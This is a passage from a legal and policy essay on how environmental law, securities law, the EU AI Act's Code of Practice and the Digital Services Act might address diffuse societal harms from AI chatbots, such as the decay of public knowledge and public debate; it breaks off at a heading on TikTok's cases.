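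The Court first had to decide whether the state had standing. The EPA argued that regulating American cars would do too little about warming to help Massachusetts, which was losing coastline to the rising sea. According to *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard Law School analysis (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), the majority rejected the assumption that a small step can't remedy an injury merely "because it is incremental", since agencies usually reduce massive problems bit by bit. The majority held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant, and told the EPA to decide on scientific grounds whether they contribute to climate change.

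The EPA answered in December 2009 with what became known as the endangerment finding. It found that six greenhouse gases, taken together across the whole atmosphere, endanger public health and welfare, and separately that emissions from new American vehicles contribute to that pollution. The EPA acknowledged that none of the health effects came from breathing the gases, and that dealing with the danger would require contributors everywhere to act. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012, and the EPA's limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles were based on it.

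In February 2026 the EPA repealed both the finding and the vehicle limits. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) doesn't dispute the science of climate change as a ground for the repeal, although an earlier draft did. Its case rests on the meaning of the statute and on how little the vehicle rules achieve:

- "Air pollution" in this part of the Act means pollution that endangers people through local or regional exposure, as smog and acid rain do. Greenhouse gases do harm only indirectly, by warming the planet.
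- The links between a car's exhaust and someone's injury are too many and too uncertain to count as "cause" or "contribute". The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* describes the new requirement as "a single, coherent causal chain".
- Congress must speak clearly before an agency settles a question of such economic and political importance, and it didn't do so here.
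- The rules are futile. Even if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the EPA concludes, the effect on temperature and sea level would be smaller than the margin of error in measuring them.

Kranz and colleagues report that the EPA modelled that effect as 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimetres of sea level rise by 2100. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates that the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs.

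The first two arguments would exclude damage to shared knowledge even more firmly than they exclude climate change. A neglected forum harms people without exposing them to anything, and each link between the chatbot and someone's bad decision depends on people's choices. The EPA argues that a forecast of harm becomes harder to call reasonable with each added link.

The futility argument resembles the principle Parfit attacked with his Harmless Torturers example, that an effect too small to notice doesn't count. Twenty-seven sources the size of the American vehicle fleet would together warm the world by about one degree, yet by this argument none of their contributions would count. The argument is stronger when one contributor's restraint really changes nothing. That isn't true of carbon dioxide, because each ton adds about as much warming as the next, so a cut always helps in proportion to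 its size. But a rule that binds only one of several chatbot companies may change nothing, because users can switch to a rival.

### What the repeal's critics answer

Kranz and colleagues point out that the phrase "local or regional exposure" appears nowhere in the vehicle section of the Act. Congress also included "climate" in the Act's list of effects on welfare. The EPA replies that in the 1970s the word meant a region's prevailing weather, and that Congress wrote a separate part of the Act when it wanted to deal with a global problem, the thinning ozone layer.

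On causation, the critics argue that the EPA is merging two questions the Supreme Court kept separate. The Court told the EPA to make a scientific judgment about danger first, and to consider cost and technology later, when designing the standards. The EPA now wants to ask whether emissions from one class of vehicles matter on their own while also weighing the cost of regulating them. Kranz and colleagues object that any share of emissions will look insignificant if the total is divided finely enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* adds that several of the arguments about the statute are really challenges to climate science, presented in a form that avoids the usual demands for evidence.

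The EPA argues that in *Massachusetts* the Court interpreted only the definition of "air pollutant" and never reviewed the 2009 finding. That reading is strained, since the majority also held that the EPA had authority to regulate these gases from new vehicles. The critics note that in 2014 the Court called greenhouse gas standards for vehicles a "modest step", even as it struck down a much wider use of the Act. But the Court may revise its precedents, and all five justices in the 2007 majority have since left the Court.

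The EPA's stronger argument is that the old reading sets no clear limit on its power. If any pollutant qualifies once it adds to a worldwide condition that eventually harms somebody, the agency could regulate almost anything, and the EPA suggests that even water vapour would count. The critics' separation of the two steps only partly answers this, because considering cost and technology limits how strictly officials can regulate but does little to limit which pollutants they can regulate. A law against damage to shared knowledge and public debate would face the same objection, because public debate can be linked to nearly every harm a society suffers.

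### The lawsuits so far

Health groups and eighteen young people challenged the repeal on the day the EPA published it. Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories, and a dozen local governments followed in March, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. In May, the young people asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continues.

Much of the argument so far has been about procedure. The EPA ran its final futility modelling after the public comment period had closed, and in April states and environmental groups asked it to reconsider for that reason, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. In June, environmental and health groups filed another lawsuit over the process (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). On 29 July most of the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause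 the case for 30 days. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a commentary that supports the repeal, accuses them of stalling. The case was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

In September the EPA also repealed its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed to drop the remaining greenhouse gas standards for them. Jones cites an estimate by the Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the repeals, that the September decision could add 7.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2047 and cause up to 84,000 early deaths. By the UN climate panel's central estimate, that much carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 0.003°C, less than a tenth of the figure the EPA calls futile for vehicles. If the estimate of deaths is right, the 84,000 people would be as impossible to identify as the 50 in the radiation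 example.

The Supreme Court is considering whether local governments can sue over climate damage under state law, in a case it heard on 5 October 2026. Boulder, Colorado, and its county want compensation from Suncor and ExxonMobil, which argue that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, displaces such claims. That argument is harder to make if the Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, and the Harvard programme notes that the repeal could lead to nuisance suits. Opponents of regulation might then face lawsuits instead, although the plaintiffs would have to prove that particular companies damaged a particular place, which the Clean Air Act let the EPA assume.

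### An association sues where its members cannot

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with the missing victim differently in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heatwaves more common. Four members also sued in their own names. Swiss courts had dismissed all their claims, partly because they found that the women weren't affected strongly enough.

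The European court rejected the four individual claims. To count as a victim, a person had to be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection, and none of the four had shown both. The judges worried that an easier test would let anyone bring a complaint on behalf of the public, which the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't allow.

The association, however, could sue without showing that any member would qualify as a victim. It had to be lawfully established, to have the protection of its members or other affected people from climate threats among its purposes, and to be genuinely able to represent them. By sixteen votes to one, the court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. It also rejected the argument that a small country's emissions are too small to matter, holding that each state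 is responsible for its own share. This is nearly the opposite of the EPA's position on futility.

Judge Tim Eicke dissented, arguing that the majority had gone beyond what the Convention allowed and created a new right. The Swiss parliament declared in June 2024 that the country was already doing enough. The judgment did not prescribe specific measures, so its practical effect depends largely on Swiss politics and on the European governments that supervise compliance.

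An association defending public knowledge could ask for similar treatment, but the court tied its reasoning to the special features of climate change. It relied on a scientific consensus and international agreements, and it criticised Switzerland for not quantifying its remaining emissions, for example through a carbon budget. A group complaining about a chatbot would have no such budget to cite.

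### The mechanisms Smuha borrows

Smuha proposes that the EU protect society from AI by copying three mechanisms from its environmental law. She chose this field because the EU treats a clean environment as an interest of society at large, whose protection shouldn't depend on whether an individual is willing to go to court.

Smuha's first proposal is public oversight. Before approving a large project such as a motorway, EU countries must assess its effects on the environment and let the public comment, including people the project would not harm. Smuha would require a similar assessment before anyone uses an AI system that could affect a societal interest. A government office that wanted AI to help decide on welfare payments, for example, would publish an assessment of the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and answer comments on it. After launch, independent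 auditors would check the system regularly. The EU already requires the largest online platforms to assess some risks of this kind.

The second, public monitoring, is modeled on the European Environment Agency, which collects and publishes independent information on the state of the environment. A similar body could track how the widespread use of AI affects particular interests over time. This would help with the knowledge gap, since people can't object to a harm they don't know about. Monitoring would also work for the public record, since an agency could publish monthly counts of forum questions or Wikipedia editors without accusing any company of wrongdoing.

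Smuha's third mechanism is a set of procedural rights from the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on environmental decisions. Everyone may ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason, and may comment on certain decisions. The convention also provides for court challenges when authorities ignore these rights or break environmental law. For AI, Smuha suggests rights to get information about systems that public bodies use, to comment before they buy one, and to challenge decisions made without a proper assessment. None of these rights would require proof of individual harm.

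Smuha describes the environmental right to go to court as open to all members of society, which somewhat overstates it. The convention lets countries require claimants to show a sufficient interest in some cases and set their own criteria in others, although it favours environmental organisations. The rights also mainly bind public authorities. Someone worried about a private chatbot that most adults use would have no public decision to comment on or challenge, unless a government had to approve the chatbot first. She says policymakers should explore extending the rights to private companies, but does not say how.

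None of the three mechanisms requires a harm threshold like the one in SB 53. Their weakness is that they mostly produce information and arguments, so an authority can still build a motorway after a thorough, public environmental assessment. But they may be a reasonable place to begin for public knowledge, because missing information is a large part of the problem.

### Units, baselines and dose curves

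Environmental law can set a limit on pollution because scientists have agreed on what to measure, what the starting point was and, at least roughly, how much damage each extra amount of a pollutant does (the dose curve). Some or all of this agreement is missing for public knowledge and public debate.

| | Unit | Baseline | Dose curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Micrograms per decilitre of blood | Close to zero | About 4 IQ points lost as a child's level rises from 2.4 to 10 |
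| Radiation | Sieverts | About 2.4 millisieverts a year from nature | 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, uncertain at low doses |
| Carbon dioxide | Tons emitted, or parts per million in the air | About 280 parts per million before industry | About 0.45°C of warming per trillion tons |
| Public knowledge | Posts, edits or errors, source by source | Older records for some sites | Not measured |
| Public debate | None agreed | None agreed | None agreed |

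Smuha accepts that AI's societal harms are harder to measure than oil spills or dirty air, but argues that even an abstract interest has concrete parts. The World Justice Project, for example, scores countries on the rule of law by rating many separate features of their institutions. However, the people who build an index have to choose the features and decide how much weight to give each one. If they choose differently, then unlike with temperature readings, their indexes can rank the same countries differently even when neither contains an error.

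The history of lead suggests that a missing dose curve need not block regulation forever. When the EPA acted in 1973, doctors could measure lead in blood but disagreed about what low levels did. The estimate in the table comes from a 2005 study, which also found that a rise from 10 to 20 micrograms per decilitre lowered IQ by only about 2 more points. The lowest doses, which had seemed harmless, therefore did the most damage per microgram. Regular measurement helped to settle the question, which is a reason to start monitoring public knowledge before anyone knows what limit to set.

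Researchers on lead always knew that more exposure was worse, but relying on AI may help public knowledge up to a point and then damage it. In the town of 101 voters, a little copying of the AI helped and a lot did damage. A rule that treated every act of copying as slightly harmful would have reduced the town's accuracy at the start.

People don't agree on whether more varied public debate is better. A country where nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes cancer has a less varied debate than one where half the population doubts it, but it is better off. An agency enforcing an ambient limit on uniformity of opinion would have to decide, subject by subject, whether people agreed because they were right.

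## Securities law: protecting a market without proof of loss

Investors share a body of information that does have an agreed unit, the dollar. A company's share price reflects what thousands of traders think the company is worth, and people who have never read its accounts rely on that price when they buy or sell. After the crash of 1929, Congress set out to keep share prices reliable. The House report on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 explained that the "competing judgments of buyers and sellers" bring a price close to a just price, and that manipulation and secrecy stop markets from working "as indices of real value".

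The Act and the rules under it forbid false or misleading statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities, such as shares and bonds. This ban has no harm threshold, so a lie can break the law even if nobody loses money. Harm becomes relevant when a person or body asks a court for a remedy, and how much harm they have to prove depends on who they are.

### Three denials of a merger

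In 1976 Combustion Engineering began talks about buying Basic Incorporated, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating, then announced in December 1978 that its board had approved an offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold their shares after the first denial sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price artificially low.

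People who sue for fraud normally have to prove reliance, meaning they knew of the false statement and acted on it. Many of these sellers had probably never heard the denials. Those who had would still have needed to prove what they would have done if Basic had told the truth. Having to settle these questions separately for thousands of investors would also have made a class action impossible.

The Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) solved the problem with a two-step presumption. First, prices in a well-developed market reflect public information, so a material public lie will distort the price. Second, anyone who trades at the market price relies on that price being undistorted. The lie therefore affects an investor through the price even if she never heard it. The Court quoted an earlier judge's description of the market as the investor's "unpaid agent", which works out a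 share's value for her.

A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that professional dealers knew about the merger talks all along, so the denials never moved the price. It could also show that a particular investor saw through the denials and sold anyway for another reason.

Only six justices took part in the decision, and two of them rejected the presumption. Justice Byron White objected that judges have no staff economists and no way to test studies of how markets behave. The oil services company Halliburton later asked the Court to abandon the presumption, citing research that prices often absorb news slowly and irrationally. The Court kept it in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it needs only the modest premise that market professionals generally take account of important public announcements and so affect prices.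 A lie can therefore move a price even if that price is inaccurate. But the Court also let companies show, before a class action goes ahead, that their statement had no effect on the price.

The presumption lets a court ask how much a lie moved the share price instead of what each of thousands of investors heard. Suppose a lie raises the price by 50 cents and investors buy 40 million shares before the truth comes out. Someone who bought 100 shares overpaid by $50, which isn't worth a lawsuit, but the buyers together overpaid by $20 million.

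### How much a fact has to matter

Securities law has a threshold, but it is based on the importance of information rather than on harm. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Supreme Court set the threshold high enough to exclude trivial facts because it feared that managers would otherwise protect themselves by burying shareholders in unimportant details.

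Under *Basic*, courts weigh both the probability and the size of an event that may never happen. Suppose a share is worth $26 without a takeover. A one-in-ten chance of a takeover at $46 adds $2 to its value, or nearly 8 percent, and most investors would want to know about that chance. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would add only 2 cents.

Basic wanted a clearer rule, under which merger talks would become material only once the companies had agreed on the deal's price and structure. The Court refused, reasoning that any rule that makes a single fact decisive will cover too much or too little, and that being easy to apply doesn't excuse this. California's legislators made the opposite choice in SB 53, setting fixed thresholds for deaths and dollar losses. The Court's approach covers more of what matters, but a company can't always tell beforehand whether it has to speak carefully.

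### Who has to prove a loss

The presumption helps private investors prove reliance, but they still have to prove that the fraud cost them money. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected investors' argument that they had suffered a loss simply by paying a price that the company's false statements had inflated. Rinehart (2005) explains that a buyer has lost nothing at the moment of purchase, because the share is worth what she paid for it.

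If a lie raises a share's price from $20 to $21, someone who buys at $21 and sells at $21 the next day has lost nothing. If she still holds the share when the truth comes out and the price falls to $20, she has lost a dollar because of the lie. If the whole market crashes before the truth comes out and she sells at $15, the lie may have nothing to do with her loss. The Las Vegas Sun's *Securities fraud standards upheld* quotes the Court as saying that private lawsuits do not exist "to provide investors with broad insurance against market losses".

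The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces these laws, does not have to prove such a loss to win a fraud case. A federal appeals court explained that private plaintiffs want compensation, whereas the government sues to deter, according to *String Of Recent Circuit Court Opinions Impact SEC Enforcement Program*. Congress also required private investors to prove loss in order to curb abusive lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, observed that this reason doesn't apply to the SEC, according to Cooley's *SEC in the Courts* (2026).

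| What they must show | Private investor | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| A material falsehood | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Yes | For some charges; for others, carelessness is enough |
| Reliance on the falsehood | Yes, but a court can presume it | No |
| A financial loss that the falsehood caused | Yes | No |
| What the defendant pays | The investors' losses | Unlawful profits, and sometimes a penalty |

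The bottom right entry was in dispute until June 2026.

### Sripetch v. SEC

Ongkaruck Sripetch took part in frauds involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. According to the Federalist Society, he bought shares at a discount, secretly paid for promotions that drove up the price, and then sold. Sometimes he and his associates traded with one another to make a share look popular. The SEC sued him and fourteen others in 2020, and he accepted judgment against him in 2023. He was also sentenced to 21 months in prison in a related criminal case, so the SEC didn't ask for a civil penalty.

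The SEC asked for disgorgement, an order to surrender unlawful profits. The Ninth Circuit's *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sripetch* (2025) records that the trial court set Sripetch's net profit at $2,251,923 and added $1,051,354 in interest.

Sripetch replied that the SEC had to show that his victims had lost money. The SEC's *Brief for the Respondent* (2026) notes that he accepted that the size of the payment depended on his profits. But by his argument, he would owe nothing unless the SEC first proved at least one dollar of loss. That is a pure harm threshold, and even a dollar might have been hard to prove. The SEC argued that investors had paid inflated prices, but the Ninth Circuit said this argument was in tension with *Dura*. To be sure of proving loss, the SEC would have had to trace individual purchases and sales across 20 companies.

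Sripetch's argument came from an earlier ruling. Courts began ordering disgorgement in SEC cases in the 1970s, and the SEC later sometimes obtained more than a defendant's net profit or sent the money to the Treasury. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that disgorgement is allowed if it doesn't exceed net profits and courts award it for victims (SCOTUSblog's *Liu v. Securities and Exchange Commission*). Congress then explicitly authorized disgorgement. In 2023 the federal appeals court in New York decided that only someone who has lost money is a "victim", and that paying anyone else would give them a windfall. The appeals courts in Boston and California disagreed.

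On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's conclusion that traditional principles of equity "do not require a showing of pecuniary loss". Equity is the branch of law that English judges developed for cases where ordinary damages gave an unfair result. Disgorgement is measured by what the wrongdoer gained from invading the victim's legally protected interests, rather than by what the victim lost, as damages are. A wrongdoer can invade those interests without making the victim poorer.

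One of the older cases in the SEC's brief illustrates the idea. A company in Washington State used a man's egg-washing machine without asking him. The machine was in storage and he lost nothing, but in 1946 the state's supreme court still made the company pay him what it had saved on labour. If nobody could claim that money, people could secretly use others' property without paying. Either the wrongdoer or the victim ends up with a windfall, and according to Baker and Erroll (2026), in *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms*, the Court held that equity traditionally prefers to take it from the wrongdoer.

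The Court ruled narrowly, assuming without deciding that the power Congress added after *Liu* is still subject to the rule that courts must award the money for victims. *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* (Campbell, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) lists other open questions, including whether the SEC can take profits from technical violations that invade no investor's protected interests. Sripetch had conceded that his frauds did invade them, so the Court didn't have to say what those interests are. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a separate opinion that disgorgement is no longer an equitable remedy, which would give defendants the right to a jury.

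### Charging for the gain instead of the loss

After *Sripetch*, a court can set a sanction using only the wrongdoer's own financial records. It does not need to estimate how many people the lie affected or how much each of them lost, and nobody has those figures for damage to public debate.

Suppose a chatbot company promises politically neutral answers, secretly slants them, and earns an extra $30 million from a client who wants the slant. Nobody could work out how many voters changed their minds. A court with the same power as in *Sripetch* could still order the company to give up the $30 million, because the lie and the profit are easier to prove than the effect on voters. US consumer law currently makes this difficult, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the Federal Trade Commission had long used to recover unlawful gains authorises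 only orders to stop the unlawful conduct.

Taking the profit alone is also a weak deterrent. If the SEC catches half of all frauds and takes only the profits, a fraud that earns $2 million still brings in $1 million on average. Governments therefore add penalties and prison. The gain can also be far smaller than the harm, as when an AI company saves a few thousand dollars by not checking its answers about voting deadlines.

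Most importantly, disgorgement requires a wrong. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the New York court that there must be a victim, and disagreed only about whether the victim must have lost money. When a chatbot gives honest answers and people stop writing for public forums, the company has profited from a lawful product, and nobody has a recognised right to the answers those people would have written.

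### Whose risks companies report

Securities law also requires companies with publicly traded shares to describe their material risks in SEC filings, which now often include risks from AI. In theory, harm to the public should appear there, since a company that hurts people will sooner or later face fines, lawsuits or lost customers, all of which matter to investors.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested this theory in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They collected 9,001 incidents, dating from 2016 to September 2026, from three public databases of harm involving AI, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems. A language model then sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed reports both before and after the event. The researchers counted an incident as disclosed if a filing named its type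 of risk beforehand or in the next report, even in a general sentence about AI.

By this lenient test, companies had disclosed the risk type for half of the incidents. The share was 67 percent for system failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars, false answers and security flaws. It was 2 percent for "social system harms", which combine three risk types:

| Type of social system harm | Incidents | Disclosed |
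|---|---|---|
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 65 | 0 |
| Large-scale disinformation and surveillance | 64 | 2 |
| Centralisation of power | 40 | 2 |

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already mentioned that type of risk in its filings. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the changes.

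Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether their result only reflected companies disclosing few risks of any kind. They randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year and repeated this a thousand times. By chance, companies would have disclosed 29 percent of the social system harms beforehand, but they actually disclosed 1 percent. Differences between companies did not explain the gap either, since Alphabet had disclosed 66 percent of its system failures beforehand and none of its social system harms. A human coder agreed closely with the model's labels, and two independent coders confirmed 89 of 94 sampled matches between an incident and a passage in a filing.

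Allmendinger and colleagues favour the explanation that companies report a harm when someone can make them pay for it. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or leave, but damage to the information ecosystem rarely gives any one person a claim. The data fit this account but can't confirm it, because they cover what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. A low figure doesn't mean that companies broke the law. If the loss of traffic to Turkish newspapers made no difference to Alphabet's profits, Alphabet had no legal duty to mention it.

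The sample also has gaps. The databases depend on news coverage, and private companies such as OpenAI, which the study links to more incidents than any company except Alphabet, file no such reports. Because the databases record individual events, they would probably not include a gradual fall in the number of people who write for public forums, so the 2 percent covers only the more visible part of the harm.

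### Reporting effects on the public

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies should also report their effects on other people, whether or not those effects cost the company anything. The EU already uses this standard, called double materiality, in its rules on sustainability reports, although none of the ten topics in those rules is specifically about AI. One argument for the standard is that publicity can change behaviour. For example, injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Another argument is that AI companies justify their products by the benefits to society, while their filings describe only the risks to investors.

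Mines report a number, however, while AI filings mostly contain prose. When an incident occurred of a type that a company had already disclosed as a risk, the company left the passage unchanged in 45 percent of cases and made only vague changes in another 44 percent. Earlier research found that after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were exposed to them, and the disclosures predicted later breaches less well. A duty to report effects on public debate could easily lead companies to add a standard paragraph to every annual report.

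It is also unclear what readers would do with the information. Investors can sell their shares, but a citizen who learns that a search engine is depriving newspapers of income can't do much about it alone. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies such as the self-driving car firm Cruise changed their systems under pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not because of their own disclosures. They suggest that authorities could instead fine companies for harm to the public, which would make that harm material to investors too. Fines would work for harms an authority can define and prove, but the hardest part of the problem is the harms it can't.

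### Public debate has no share price

*Basic*'s presumption depends on the share price. When a company corrects a false statement, economists can estimate how much the statement had distorted its share price by comparing that price with the rest of the market over the following hours. Traders also have a reason to find errors, because they can profit by betting against overpriced shares. People who correct a false belief in a public forum earn almost nothing. Prediction markets put a price on a few public questions, such as who will win an election, but not on whether voters understand a tax reform.

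The materiality standard is hard to transfer to public debate. The idea of a "reasonable investor" works because investors mostly want the same thing, a good return. Voters want different things, so an official who decided which facts would matter to a reasonable voter would be taking a political position on many subjects. Almost everyone does agree on which facts matter for some narrow subjects, such as the date of an election for anyone who wants to vote, or the correct dose for anyone who takes a medicine.

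Securities law also mainly regulates people who chose to enter a market, such as companies that sell shares to the public and traders. But anyone can join a public debate, and in the United States the constitution protects many false statements made in it. AI developers are a small group of companies that could have duties similar to those in securities law, at least for claims about their own products. A regulator could punish a developer for lying about how often its chatbot is wrong, without proving that the lie had hurt anyone. Applying the same rule to everything the chatbot tells its users about the world would be much harder.

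Even in securities markets, the law protects prices only against lies and manipulation. The 1934 House report is based on the assumption that buyers and sellers form competing judgments. If most traders came to rely on the same imperfect AI model, they would make the same errors, and prices could drift away from real value without anyone deceiving anybody. A court would then have no false statement to punish or unlawful profit to take away.

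## AI and platform rules that protect society as a whole

Two European laws can apply even when no one has made a false statement or an unlawful profit. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to identify and reduce risks to society. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires much the same of the largest online platforms and search engines. A company can break either law before anyone is harmed, by failing to assess a risk properly or doing too little to reduce it.

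The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA) both use thresholds that measure size instead of harm. The AI Act presumes that a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The DSA's strictest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

### A definition that includes everyone

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* sets three conditions for a "systemic risk":

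- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it damages, or could predictably damage, people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, or "the society as a whole".
- It can spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

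None of these conditions requires a victim, a single event or a set number of deaths. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act includes negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content among its examples. The definition therefore covers what Smuha calls societal harm, which SB 53 and the Act's ban on manipulation leave out.

The first condition, that a risk be specific to the most advanced models, is the main obstacle for the chatbot that answers well while the public record decays. Stack Overflow was already losing activity in the months after ChatGPT's release, when the model behind ChatGPT was much weaker than today's best. A developer could therefore argue that any decent chatbot causes this loss. The comparison is also always with the strongest models of the day, so an ability that counted as high-impact in 2023 may no longer count, even if it still causes harm.

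The Commission could reply that better models increase the loss. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people learn less as the AI becomes more precise, so each new generation of models would add some damage. Nobody knows yet which reading a court would accept.

### Four risks on every list

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

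The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

The chapter sorts risks into five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A developer starts from these types and draws up a list of candidates. The chapter's examples include risks to democratic processes, to freedom of expression and information, and from false content. The developer then analyses each candidate and decides which are systemic. Four risks go on every developer's list whatever the analysis finds:

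- helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

For each of these four risks, the developer must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. It must estimate the probability and severity of every risk on its list, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

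Harmful manipulation means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The chapter gives special attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't detect. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this in their eight-week trial of hidden persuasion and found almost no effect. A developer would still have to assess this kind of influence, because the chapter's wording, unlike the ban in Article 5(1)(a), doesn't require significant harm to a person or group.

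The words "strategic" and "targeting" still exclude a chatbot that gives everyone its honest best answer. A developer worried about the decline of public knowledge would have to add that risk to its own list, under risks to society as a whole. It has little reason to do so, because it would then have to justify every release against a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

The chapter also keeps a harm threshold for reporting incidents. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The report must give the incident's start and end dates and identify the victim or affected group. The gradual loss of contributors to a forum has no obvious dates or victims to report.

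### How OpenAI applied the Code

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both the Code and California's SB 53. The framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models, "including" the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The word "including" leaves room for other kinds of severe harm, but the definition's only example comes from the California law, and the definition doesn't contain the phrase "society as a whole."

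The framework covers all four mandatory risks, but not in the same depth:

| Mandatory risk | Does OpenAI estimate probability and severity? | Published risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Three |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Three |
| Loss of control | Yes | Three, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet | None |

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, and the Code has made it list the subject again, but it hasn't yet published a way to decide when a model is too manipulative to release. This appears to fall short of the Code, which requires tiers for all four risks, but OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of a fuller framework, which may include them. The AI Office, unlike the public, is entitled to see the full version.

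OpenAI explains the gap by saying that testing a model before release does little to prevent influence campaigns, which are easier to counter by monitoring its use afterwards. Research on persuasion partly supports this. In Velez and colleagues' trial, hidden persuasion had far less effect than open argument, so a model's skill in open argument is a poor guide to its influence in everyday use.

Persuasive ability can be measured. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters and found the AI more persuasive. A developer could set one tier at the level of a trained human, which current models would already have passed, and a higher one that they have not yet reached. OpenAI could also monitor use after release and still specify what result would make it restrict or withdraw a model, which its framework does not do.

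### What the largest platforms must assess

Article 34 of the DSA covers services that are already in use. At least once a year, and before launching a feature that could have a critical impact, the largest platforms and search engines must assess the risks that come from the design, functioning or use of their service. Four groups of risk are mandatory:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and a varied press;
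- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects on public health and minors, gender-based violence, and "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being.

Any actual or foreseeable negative effect on civic discourse counts, whereas harm to a person's well-being has to be serious. Most of the harm thresholds discussed so far, by contrast, set a limit for injuries and do not mention public debate. Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it finds by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The company must also send its assessment to the Commission, pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and publish a version of both the assessment and the audit report.

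Outside researchers can also check on companies. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers vetted by the authorities can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly visible on the service.

The companies published their first assessments in late 2024. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and a coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in 2025 and found that the companies wrote mostly about what users post and much less about risks from their own design, such as recommendation algorithms. The reports also contained little data showing that the companies' measures worked. Auditors can check that a company carried out an assessment and followed a sensible method, but they can't easily judge its conclusion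 because the DSA doesn't state how much damage to civic discourse is acceptable.

### TikTok's cases

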